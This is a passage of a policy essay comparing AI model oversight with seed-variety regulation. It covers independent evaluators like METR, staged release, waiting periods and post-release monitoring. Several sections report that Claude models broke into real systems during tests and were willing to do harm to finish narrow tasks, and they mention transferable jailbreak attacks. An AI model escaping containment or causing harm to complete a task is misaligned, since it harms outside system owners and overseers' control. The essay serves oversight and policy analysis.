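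Placing six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the September accord would cost about 11 million dollars a year, assuming 300,000 dollars per evaluator, including overheads but not computing. In 2024 Congress set aside up to 10 million dollars for the centre's predecessor as a whole. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise funding. Until Congress passes something like it, the administration can reorganise the centre at will, whereas Germany's variety office has been backed by law since 1953.

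The other two bills would rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that could pay market salaries and expand faster than a federal agency. But a verifier paid by developers has a reason to please them, and developers could seek out a lenient one, as breeders can in the EU. The government could prevent this by collecting the fees itself and assigning a verifier to each model. It could also check the verifiers more thoroughly than British officials check seed trials, because its staff could rerun a sample of a verifier's tests on the same model in a few days.

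Some developers already choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, along with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Accenture, a consulting firm, also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services to its clients, so a regulator would have to look beyond shareholdings to judge Accenture's independence.

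### Letting outsiders near the weights

A breeder who enters a wheat variety in trials gives the testers seed that anyone can sow to grow more of the same. Hybrid maize is safer to hand over because plants grown from its grain differ from the hybrid. A model's weights are like the wheat seed, except that a thief can copy them in hours. If a company sent its weights to several testing bodies, the weights would be only as secure as the least secure body.

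Letting testers send the model questions over the internet avoids this, and is enough for many evaluations. But testers then can't see how the developer trained the model or easily study its internal workings. They also can't be sure they are testing the same model that customers will get, unless an inspector checks it against a registered copy.

Six employees of METR, an outside organization, work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement keeps sensitive material on Anthropic's machines, but it gives the company control over the conditions of the work. The article also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

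Outside testers can cause accidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The same outside partner built all four tests, and a mistake in the setup had left the models connected to the internet. Outside scrutiny also helped uncover the fourth incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set. It noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found the incident in the missed set.

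### What METR could check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can and can't establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims the developer didn't intend. Its reasons included that the models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what went wrong.

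In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their reason for agreeing gets weaker as models become more capable, so their verdict is little evidence about the risk from later models.

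Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, like a seed official who reads a breeder's account of its trials without visiting a field. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Even so, the internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, though METR made some minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

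That month Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still redact confidential information. METR can say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether the redactions matter. In November METR used its greater access to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it found it plausible that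 those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR published everything it saw in October, which was little, but in November it saw much more and had to ask readers to trust its judgement. Canadian breeders have confidentiality during the trials but lose it on registration, so growers can then check the committee's work. Full publication would be harder for AI, because some of the evidence could help attackers or competitors for years. A second team of evaluators with the same access could check the first team's work without making anything public.

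*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's team had moved in and before Anthropic gave up its veto, so part of the criticism is out of date, but the point about revocable access still holds.

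Social ties haven't stopped METR from publishing findings unwelcome to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. These ties could still affect which questions METR's staff ask and how much they accept on trust.

Giving examiners authority is the harder problem. When a Canadian committee votes against a wheat variety, the breeder normally can't sell it and has to appeal to change the decision. When METR finds an Anthropic report inadequate, Anthropic may improve the next one, but no rule requires it to hold back a model. METR's October verdict also came three months after the date the report covered. However good the examiner is, the company still makes the decision if it can end the examiner's access, choose what the public sees and release the model regardless.

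## Release in steps, and keeping trials contained

An official who can refuse a product can also release it in stages, to a growing group of users, with a decision at each step. Staged release limits the damage if the product turns out badly, and the early users provide evidence that a trial can't. But it works only while the product stays within the chosen group, and in two expensive cases American crops spread beyond it.

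### The German funnel

More than 100 winter wheats enter Germany's official trials each year, and about 15 to 20 per cent of them reach the market, according to Laidig and colleagues. Most of the others leave early, because the office judges the candidates again after each harvest. Laidig, Feike and colleagues (2021) report in *Long-term breeding progress of yield, yield-related, and disease resistance traits* that a quarter to a third of cereal candidates stay for all three seasons. Of 100 wheats, then, some 25 to 33 go through the last season and 15 to 20 get listed. The German data that Hartung and colleagues analysed imply a lower figure, about 12.

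Farmers rarely encounter a candidate variety during its trials. The office grows each wheat at up to 30 places, with two or three plots under each of two or three treatments. The plots are so small that even the largest plan covers less than a third of a hectare per variety, so a candidate that fails badly spoils only a few plots. The country grows about 3.2 million hectares of winter wheat.

Once a variety is listed, the law no longer limits how much seed the breeder may sell. The German states usually test it for two more years before they recommend it, so cautious farmers can wait for the recommendation and others can plant sooner. Even without a legal limit, a new wheat spreads slowly, partly because breeders need several harvests to build up seed. About 9 per cent of the varieties in Laidig and colleagues' trial data went on to cover more than a tenth of the wheat area, and they took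 about eight years from their first trial to get there. An AI company doesn't face this delay and can offer a new model to millions of people on the day it finishes testing, so someone has to decide how fast to release it.

### Permission short of full listing

Between the trial plot and unrestricted sale, seed law has several intermediate permissions, and they limit exposure in different ways.

| Permission | What limits exposure | What moves the variety on |
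|---|---|---|
| EU authorisation to sell seed under test | A cap on the quantity of seed, and a warning label | Passing the ordinary DUS and VCU tests |
| Canadian interim registration | An expiry date | The evidence that was missing, such as milling results |
| Canadian regional registration | Sale only in named regions | Good trial results from other regions |
| Canadian contract registration | A closed chain from grower to buyer | Usually nothing, because the limit is meant to last |

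Under a 2004 Commission decision, an EU member state may let a breeder sell seed of a variety while its application for listing is pending, so that farmers can try it in their own fields. For wheat, the cap is 0.3 per cent of the seed the country uses in a year. In Germany that would sow nearly 10,000 hectares, about 30,000 times the area of the official plots, which is a very large step for a variety that officials are still testing. The step is defensible for ordinary wheat because the main danger is a poor harvest for farmers who read the label and chose to take part. Their experience helps the breeder, but the listing still depends on the official trials.

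Interim registration in Canada suits a variety with one open question, such as how a wheat mills and bakes in commercial quantities, which nobody can find out from trial plots. The registration lapses on a set date unless the breeder supplies the evidence, so no official has to prove that the variety is bad.

Contract registration covers crops that would do harm if mixed with ordinary grain. Rapeseed high in erucic acid makes good industrial oil but poor food oil, so farmers grow it under contract for a company that buys the whole crop. The company loses money if the seed goes astray, so it has its own reason to keep the crop separate.

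### StarLink: feed but not food

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on a limit of this kind for StarLink, an Aventis CropScience maize that made its own insecticide. In May 1998 the agency licensed it for animal feed, industrial uses and seed production, but not for human food. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), this was because the insecticidal protein, Cry9C, shared several molecular properties with known food allergens. The protein survived heat and was slow to break down in digestion, and tests for allergenicity were inconclusive. Segarra and Rawson (2001) explain in *StarLink Corn Controversy* that the EPA set the permitted level in food at zero because it could not name a safe amount.

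Farmers planted less than 4,000 hectares of StarLink in 1998 and almost 100,000 in 1999, according to CTAHR's *GMOs and Human Health III*, a University of Hawaii bulletin. StarLink mixed easily with other maize. Its pollen blew into neighbouring fields, its kernels looked like any other yellow maize, and American farmers deliver to grain elevators that pool the harvests of many farms. Unlike buyers of industrial rapeseed, farmers growing StarLink had no financial incentive to keep it separate. Some later said nobody had told them about the restriction.

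In September 2000, a coalition of campaigners called Genetically Engineered Food Alert found StarLink maize in taco shells, according to Flora (2000), *Unapproved GMO Corn Enters US Food Supply*. Neither the EPA nor Aventis had noticed it. Kraft Foods, which made the shells, confirmed the result and recalled them. Food manufacturers eventually recalled nearly 300 products, according to Lin's *StarLink*. StarLink made up only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of American maize, but later estimates suggested that traces may have reached more than half of the supply.

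Aventis gave up its licence in October. According to The Seattle Times' *Maker pulls biotech corn after second taco-shell recall* (2000), the EPA said the company had been responsible for restricting StarLink to animal feed and that this responsibility "clearly was not met". The Department of Agriculture bought the maize from farmers at 25 cents a bushel above the local price, and Aventis had to repay the department. Discover magazine wrote the following year that the total cost might exceed a billion dollars. Three years after the withdrawal, more than 1 per cent of tested maize samples still contained StarLink, according to Grist's *Banned Biotech Corn Variety Still Showing Up in U.S. Food Supplies*.

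Hardly any of this cost came from illness. The EPA called the health risk extremely low, and CDC staff who examined people reporting allergic reactions found no evidence that Cry9C was the cause. The cost arose because the rules allowed no trace of the grain in food, and nobody could keep it separate. In 2001 the EPA decided not to approve any more crops for feed alone.

### LibertyLink rice: a trial that had ended

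In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that American long-grain rice contained traces of LLRICE601, one of several LibertyLink rices engineered to survive a herbicide. StarLink had reached the market legally, but no authority had approved LLRICE601 for sale. Aventis and a predecessor had grown it in field trials between 1998 and 2001, under rules meant to keep trial plants away from other rice, and had then dropped it. Bayer bought the business in 2002 and had to deal with the contamination.

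Riceland Foods, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, found the traces early in 2006 while testing its rice. Investigators followed them to Cheniere, a conventional variety from Louisiana State University, whose research station had also hosted some of the trials. The contamination was in the foundation seed, the stock from which growers multiply all later seed of a variety. The department investigated for more than a year but could not establish whether pollen or a seed mix-up had caused it.

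Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests on every shipment, and the price fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers. As with StarLink, no one showed that the rice had hurt anybody, and the department cleared it for sale three months after the announcement.

The LLRICE601 trial plots were tiny compared with StarLink's fields, but the limit on area gave little protection because the rice got into seed. Farmers sow seed again, so a few stray plants can become a national problem in a few seasons. StarLink got mostly into grain, which people eat once. Exposure to LLRICE601 also kept growing after the trial had ended, when nobody was looking for it.

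### Restricted access to strong models

AI companies have begun to release some models in steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview was the first it published for a model it did not put on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before using it widely inside the company, staff held their first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour. They began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later Anthropic announced that a small group of organisations that maintain important software would get access, only for cybersecurity work. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

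The 24-hour review ended in approval, but Anthropic reports that it found problems in its own safety processes after staff had used the model. A day is a short time for a review, and the wider internal use served as the real second stage.

Anthropic has since extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries and later added programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The page also states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work, and vetted users get Mythos.

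Like StarLink, this is one product with a permitted use and a forbidden one, but Anthropic is better placed to enforce the restriction. Every request passes through computers that the company controls or can monitor, whereas Aventis had to trust thousands of farmers and grain elevator operators. The weak points are the vetting and the outputs, because somebody can steal a vetted user's account, and an attack program that the model writes for a legitimate customer can be copied and shared like any other file.

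A company can withdraw a model it hosts from all its customers within a day, as Anthropic did in June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals, and the company switched both models off for everyone. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not cut off foreign nationals alone because it had no way of checking users' nationality. The elevators had the same difficulty separating one kind of maize from another. Access to the models returned after about three weeks, with tighter safeguards.

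The evidence an AI model needs to move to the next release step is less settled than the evidence seed law requires for a crop variety. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, so the restriction was voluntary. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, improved. Anthropic itself decides when it has met that condition.

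### A wait before a model helps build the next

A company's own researchers are also users, and frontier models now do much of their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

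Seed law has no equivalent to Amodei's rule, which would make a developer wait some time before using a new model to develop the next one. A breeder can cross a promising wheat with another in the year it enters trials, and usually does, because waiting for the listing would delay the next generation by years. The difference exists because a new wheat does not speed up wheat breeding, while a model that is better at research shortens the time to its successor and leaves people less time to notice that something is wrong with it.

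Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. In their forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay ASI that long. Their numbers depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI research can go. Their explanation is harder to dispute, since a wait deprives researchers only of the new model's advantage over the one already in use.

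A waiting period would be more useful if somebody tested the model during it. A third season of wheat trials at least gives a better estimate of the yield. If the waiting period ends on a fixed day, even a model that behaved badly during it would be released. When Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, it said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.

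Competition explains why the company chose 14 days even though its chief executive recommends at least 60. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Breeders who enter wheat trials in the same year all wait the same length of time, so waiting puts none of them behind the others. A legal waiting period would have the same effect on AI companies, at least those under American law.

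### When the test does the harm

Some of the worst AI behaviour of 2026 happened during tests. Security testers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards to find out the most it can do, which makes a test more dangerous than ordinary use if the model can reach the outside world. The four break-ins by Claude models followed a faulty setup, but the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its exercise. Anthropic notes that this was the institute's standard practice at the time, and the institute has since ended it.

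Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) faults both the models and the security around the tests. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Good containment would have made the models' faults less harmful, much as a wider gap between fields reduces the effect of unwanted traits carried in pollen.

People found these escapes late, as they did in the LibertyLink case. One of the four dated from January, and Anthropic identified it only in August. But Anthropic had kept records that rice growers never had. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. It could then notify everyone affected, whereas the Department of Agriculture never learned how the rice got out.

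A law that required more testing would also create more chances for accidents, especially if several private verifiers each ran models without safeguards. The rules could require someone who didn't build the test to confirm, before each series of runs, that the environment has no route to outside systems. They could also require a person able to stop the test to monitor it live. Crop testers can't contain a field trial this way, because a stray plant may have shed its pollen by the time they see it.

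### Why publishing weights can't be a trial

Amodei argued in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that authorities should be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it fails safety standards. Both are possible when the model runs on company servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run them on private machines and pass them on. The developer can withdraw the official copy and change the licence, but it cannot find or delete the copies people have already downloaded or shared.

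Limiting the number of recipients doesn't solve this, because one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to spread the weights, just as one contaminated stock of foundation seed was enough to spread the rice. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

Published model weights are in one way harder to contain than seed. Most American maize farmers buy fresh hybrid seed every year, so StarLink became rarer once companies stopped selling it. Weights can be copied indefinitely without degrading. The risk can even grow after publication, because users can remove the safeguards and keep finding new techniques, and the developer can do nothing about it.

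A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can still start by running the model on its own servers for some months while outsiders attack it. Publication has to be the last step because it is permanent, and the evidence for it should be strong enough to leave a margin for techniques that nobody has yet invented. The decision is easier if equally capable weights are already public, because one more set adds little danger.

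## Monitoring and withdrawal after release

A release decision that was right at the time can be wrong five years later. A wheat variety's genes stay the same after listing, but the fungi that attack it keep evolving, so resistance that held through every official trial may fail. Seed authorities and growers' organisations therefore keep testing varieties that are already on the market.

### How fast varieties age

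The German variety office grows some well-known varieties year after year as checks, and its records show how they age. Laidig and colleagues used results for 49 of these winter wheats, grown both with and without fungicides and growth regulators. Over ten years, the wheats lost 0.28 tonnes per hectare more without treatment than with it, about as much as yields in German wheat trials rose in four years. In triticale, a cross between wheat and rye, the extra loss was 0.57 tonnes per hectare.

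Disease scores also got worse. Over ten years, the brown rust score of untreated wheat rose by 1.31 points relative to treated wheat. German examiners score disease from 1 (a clean plot) to 9 (more than 61 per cent of leaf area diseased). A rise from 3 to 4 means the diseased share of the leaf area grows from 2–5 to 5–8 per cent.

Ageing may not explain all of this. A variety gets a year older every calendar year, so ageing looks the same in the data as any other steady change, such as a warming climate. If ageing changes the yield by $\delta$ a year and everything else changes it by $\gamma$, trials of an old variety measure only the sum $\delta + \gamma$. Subtracting the untreated result from the treated one removes whatever affects both equally. But trial staff used increasing amounts of growth regulator on the treated plots over the years, so better spraying may account for part of the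 widening gap.

Planting a crop more widely can help diseases adapt to it faster. Triticale had almost no disease when German farmers took it up, because no fungus had adapted to it. They grew 20,000 hectares in 1988 and 358,200 in 2019. Brown rust attacked it regularly from 1998, powdery mildew broke out in 2001, and yellow rust followed in 2014. Laidig and colleagues attribute the spread of the adapted strains to the increase in planted area, which gave them far more triticale to infect.

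### Listings that expire

Under an EU Council directive, a crop variety's listing lasts until the end of the tenth calendar year after acceptance. A wheat variety listed in 2026 would stay on the register until the end of 2036, and the breeder would have to apply by the end of 2034 to renew the listing. If the listing lapsed, the country could let merchants sell the remaining seed until 30 June 2039 at the latest.

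To renew a listing, the authority checks that farmers still grow enough of the variety to justify keeping it and that it still passes the identity test. It doesn't repeat the merit test, so a wheat that has lost its disease resistance can be renewed as long as it remains popular. Poor performance is no reason for early removal either. A government must revoke a listing if the variety is no longer distinct, uniform and stable, and may do so if the breeder gave false information or broke the rules.

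Under a separate power, a government can apply to ban a variety that threatens other crops, human health or the environment. If the danger is imminent, the government can impose the ban as soon as it has applied, and a final decision must follow within three months. This power would suit a case like the toxic Lenape potato, whereas it is up to farmers to stop growing a wheat that merely yields less than it used to.

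Under the EU's AI Act, certificates for high-risk AI systems already expire after at most five years, or four for some uses. Those terms would be too long for a frontier model, since people find new ways to use and attack it within months. A one-year approval would fit better, and in a few days testers could repeat the original safety tests with the latest prompts, tools and attacks. This would also show whether the original safety margin was large enough.

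Renewing an AI model's approval should therefore include the test that seed renewals leave out. Retesting old models would take testers away from new ones, though a developer could avoid retesting by retiring the model. But retirement can be bad for users. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A sell-off period like the one for seed would give businesses a few months to switch models. It would make sense after a routine expiry but not after a failed safety test, when the emergency rule is the better precedent.

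### Yellow rust in Britain, 2025 and 2026

Britain set up a national survey of cereal diseases in 1967, after yellow rust broke through the resistance of a wheat called Rothwell Perdix, according to *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*. Farmers, agronomists and breeders post infected leaves to it free of charge. Staff at Niab, the plant science institute that runs the survey, multiply the spores and put them on a set of wheats that each carry a known resistance gene. If the rust grows on one of them, the strain has overcome that gene. The National Agricultural Library's *United Kingdom Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey* describes tests of up to 100 samples of each rust a year, with priority for samples from varieties rated highly resistant.

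Scientists moved the gene Yr15 into bread wheat from a wild relative in the late 1980s, and it gave nearly complete protection against yellow rust for more than three decades. By 2025, varieties that Niab had confirmed as carriers made up 58.7 per cent of the British certified wheat seed market.

In late March 2025, staff found yellow rust on supposedly resistant wheats in an unsprayed Recommended List trial near Sunderland. AHDB's *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025) describes how the levy board and breeders came to suspect that the resistance gene Yr15 had failed and sent leaves to the survey. The new rust strain had probably arisen by mutation in late 2024.

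| Step | Time after the first sighting |
|---|---|
| AHDB tells growers not to rely on its published rust ratings | one to two weeks |
| Survey confirms that the strain has overcome Yr15 | two months |
| AHDB publishes new ratings | four and a half months |
| Merchants have more seed of resistant feed wheats | about 18 months |
| New Recommended List adds several more resistant wheats | 20 months |

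AHDB normally bases its rust ratings on three years of trials. This time it used only the 2025 harvest, because results from before the strain existed would have made the affected varieties look safe. It had done this only once before, in 2016, according to AHDB's *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* (2025). A single season gives a less precise average, but the older data described a disease that had since changed.

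Twelve of the 38 wheats on the list fell by two to five points for yellow rust resistance on the British scale, which is the reverse of the German one and gives the most resistant varieties a 9. They included Dawsum and Champion, two of the three most widely grown, according to Farmers Weekly's *Popular wheat varieties see dramatic falls in yellow rust ratings*. Because the strain had not reached every trial, the average ratings still overstated some varieties' resistance. AHDB also keeps a watch list, now based on the three trial sites with the worst rust, according to Agronomist & Arable Farmer.

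Growers responded mainly by spraying, and the dry spring of 2025 let them treat crops on time. Farmers Weekly's *Cereals 2025* (2025) reports that so many leading feed wheats were affected that a wholesale switch to other varieties that autumn wasn't realistic. Even AHDB's next list recommended some new feed wheats susceptible to yellow rust, according to Agronomist & Arable Farmer's *New Group 1 joins ‘more focused’ wheat list*.

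The strain came back in 2026. Of the first 57 rust samples the survey received, 34 came from varieties with Yr15, according to Niab's *Winter Wheat Yellow Rust Spring 2026 Update* (2026). Farmers Weekly's *How yellow rust threat is reshaping wheat choices for 2026* reports that the strain had spread across the country by summer, when more than half of the wheat crop still carried the gene. An agronomist quoted there expected the strain to persist until farmers changed their mix of varieties. Jones (2026), in *Cereals 2026*, reported that more seed of resistant feed wheats would be available that autumn. The list of 30 November added KWS Checkmate, which has the top rating for yellow rust resistance. In trials without fungicide, it yielded as much as the treated check varieties, according to FarmingUK's *New wheat hits 100% untreated yield benchmark in AHDB crop lists* (2026).

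The survey and the trials gave farmers a warning within weeks, but replacing the seed took well over a year. Champion and Dawsum remained legal to sell throughout.

### Finding AI failures early

The failure showed up early in the Sunderland plots because nobody had sprayed them. The filters that AI companies put around their models protect users but can also hide that somebody has found a new way to make a model misbehave. A developer or regulator could keep a copy of each model without its filters and try newly published attacks on it every week.

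In Britain, researchers test young plants of each wheat variety against 25 samples of rust, and the variety counts as susceptible if any one sample infects it, according to AHDB. A rating for jailbreak resistance could work the same way, since an attacker needs only one method that works. A regulator could update the rating whenever someone published a new attack, without reopening the approval.

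The survey also accepts leaves from anyone, so a breeder can't hide a failure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, similarly provides for reports from the public as well as from companies. Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins, so a reporting deadline needs to be paired with a duty to look for incidents.

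European scientists check for rust on a schedule. In 2026 they sowed wheats with known resistance genes at 77 official trial sites to see where rust would attack them. Aarhus University's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026* (2026) reports that observers had by then seen the new strain in 13 countries. Steady funding matters for such monitoring. A previous European early-warning project depended on a grant that ended in April 2022, and AgroPages reported that its partners were already discussing how to keep the system going.

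### The maize blight of 1970

The worst failure of resistance in American farming came from a type of cytoplasm that many maize varieties shared. Cytoplasm is the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and a maize plant inherits it from its mother. Breeders called this type T because it was found in Texas. Hybrid maize seed comes from a cross between two parent lines, and the mother line must not pollinate itself. Seed companies once paid crews to pull off its tassels, the male flowers. In the 1950s they began to use mother lines with T cytoplasm, which produced no working pollen and so didn't need detasseling.

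By 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize had T cytoplasm, though the hybrids came from many companies and differed widely in their other genes. That year a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread north from Florida through the Corn Belt. It produced a toxin, and plants with T cytoplasm were extremely sensitive to it. Researchers later traced both this sensitivity and the plants' lack of pollen to the same gene. The average American yield fell from 5.4 tonnes per hectare in 1969 to 4.5 in 1970. The blight destroyed an estimated 15 per cent of the crop, worth about a billion dollars, and some southern fields were a total loss.

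In 1961 Mercado and Lantican had already reported from the Philippines that maize with T cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to the blight, but American breeders did not see the same damage at home and took it for a local problem. In 1969 some American seed fields and trial plots with T cytoplasm showed damage too, but by then the companies were already producing the seed for 1970.

The seed industry replaced T cytoplasm in about two years. Companies grew extra seed in Hawaii, Florida and Latin America during the winter of 1970, and went back to pulling tassels. Normal seed was still short in 1971, so many farmers sowed mixtures or risked planting T maize. The weather that summer was less favourable to the fungus, and by 1972 most seed was safe. The replacement was quick partly because maize multiplies more than a hundredfold in a generation, compared with about fortyfold for wheat.

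Even after the new race appeared, a variety trial could have shown that a particular hybrid was susceptible, but not that most of the country's other hybrids would fail with it. Suppose ten varieties each cover a tenth of the land, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of losing its resistance in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half the area fails in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten rely on the same gene, the chance is 1 in 20. The average loss and the trial results are the same in both cases.

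Britain had a similar concentration in 2025. AHDB estimated that Yr15 was in about a third of the varieties on its list but more than half of the wheat area, because ten varieties account for 75 per cent of that area. Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* reports that about 40 per cent of the candidates for future lists also carried the gene. Breeders don't always tell AHDB which resistance genes their wheats contain, and Paul Gosling, who manages its Recommended Lists, says his team has little expertise to interpret such information. Clare Lewis of the John Innes Centre, a plant research institute, wants breeders to disclose more and geneticists to sit on the committees that choose varieties.

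### Many products, few models

Thousands of AI products run on models from a handful of developers. Buyers may see no connection between a hospital's note-taking tool and a bank's customer service agent, but both could fail on the same day if they use the same model. Testing each product separately would miss this shared risk, just as testing maize hybrids separately did.

Different models can also share weaknesses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes strings of text, found using freely available models, that defeat safety training. The strings also worked on models whose internals the researchers could not see, succeeding in up to 84 per cent of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers developed the attacks on Vicuna,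 a model trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

A regulator could therefore ask developers to declare each model's ancestry, including any other model whose weights or outputs were used to train it. It could also measure how much of the market depends on each base model and each filter. It could base this on use, since the British list shows how far use can differ from the number of products. Banks and hospitals could keep a second model from an unrelated developer ready for essential work.

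Concentration also has an advantage in AI that it lacked in maize. If one company runs the model behind a thousand products, one repair protects all of them, whereas the seed companies had to grow a new crop for every field. The benefit depends on the company finding the flaw before attackers exploit it widely, and on the repair not causing a new one.

### Duties that outlast approval

American regulators have tried to slow the loss of crops' resistance to insects by requiring growers and seed firms to follow certain practices after approval. The Environmental Protection Agency grants temporary, conditional licenses for maize and cotton that make their own insecticide, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The best-known condition is the refuge, an area of ordinary plants where insects without resistance to Bt can survive. These insects mate with the few resistant ones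 from the Bt field, and if resistance requires two copies of a gene, the offspring die when they feed on Bt plants.

Let $q$ be the frequency of the resistance gene in the insect population and $f$ the share of land in refuge. If Bt plants kill every insect that lacks two copies, and the insects mate at random, the frequency rises in each generation by about

$$\Delta q \approx \frac{1-f}{f}\,q^2$$

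With a starting frequency of 1 in 1,000 and a 20 per cent refuge, the resistance gene takes roughly 250 generations to become common, which is more than a century for an insect that breeds twice a year. With a 5 per cent refuge, it takes about 50 generations. With no refuge, nearly all the survivors of the first generation are resistant, and so are their offspring.

In the Corn Belt, growers of the early Bt maizes generally had to plant a 20 per cent refuge. The seed companies had to survey growers' compliance every year, test insects for resistance and report the results. In 2009 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, used the companies' surveys to estimate that about one grower in four was breaking the refuge rules. Growers had little incentive to comply, because a refuge reduces a farmer's yield now to protect the whole district later.

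The companies' monitoring had gaps too. Maize that resists the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat the roots, went on sale in 2003. In 2011 Gassmann and colleagues reported resistant beetles in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, which studied Iowa fields where farmers had sown the same kind of Bt maize for at least three years in a row. These maizes never killed rootworms as thoroughly as the refuge strategy assumes, so resistance could build up faster than the formula suggests. That year the agency's scientists judged Monsanto's monitoring programme inadequate, but the maize stayed on sale.

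The duties worked better in Puerto Rico and Arizona. When fall armyworms in Puerto Rico became resistant to another Bt maize in 2006, its makers stopped selling it there. In Arizona, most cotton growers kept their refuges, university scientists tested the insects, and the pink bollworm remained susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade. Growers and officials eradicated the insect from American cotton by 2018, helped by releases of sterile moths. In India, where few farmers planted refuges, the pink bollworm had become resistant by 2009.

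From 2010 some seed companies mixed refuge seed into the bag of Bt maize, so farmers complied by sowing it. The same approach suits AI, because a business that builds on a model has a reason to loosen safeguards that annoy its customers, much as a farmer has a reason to skip the refuge. A developer can run the most important safeguards on its own computers, where the business can't remove them.

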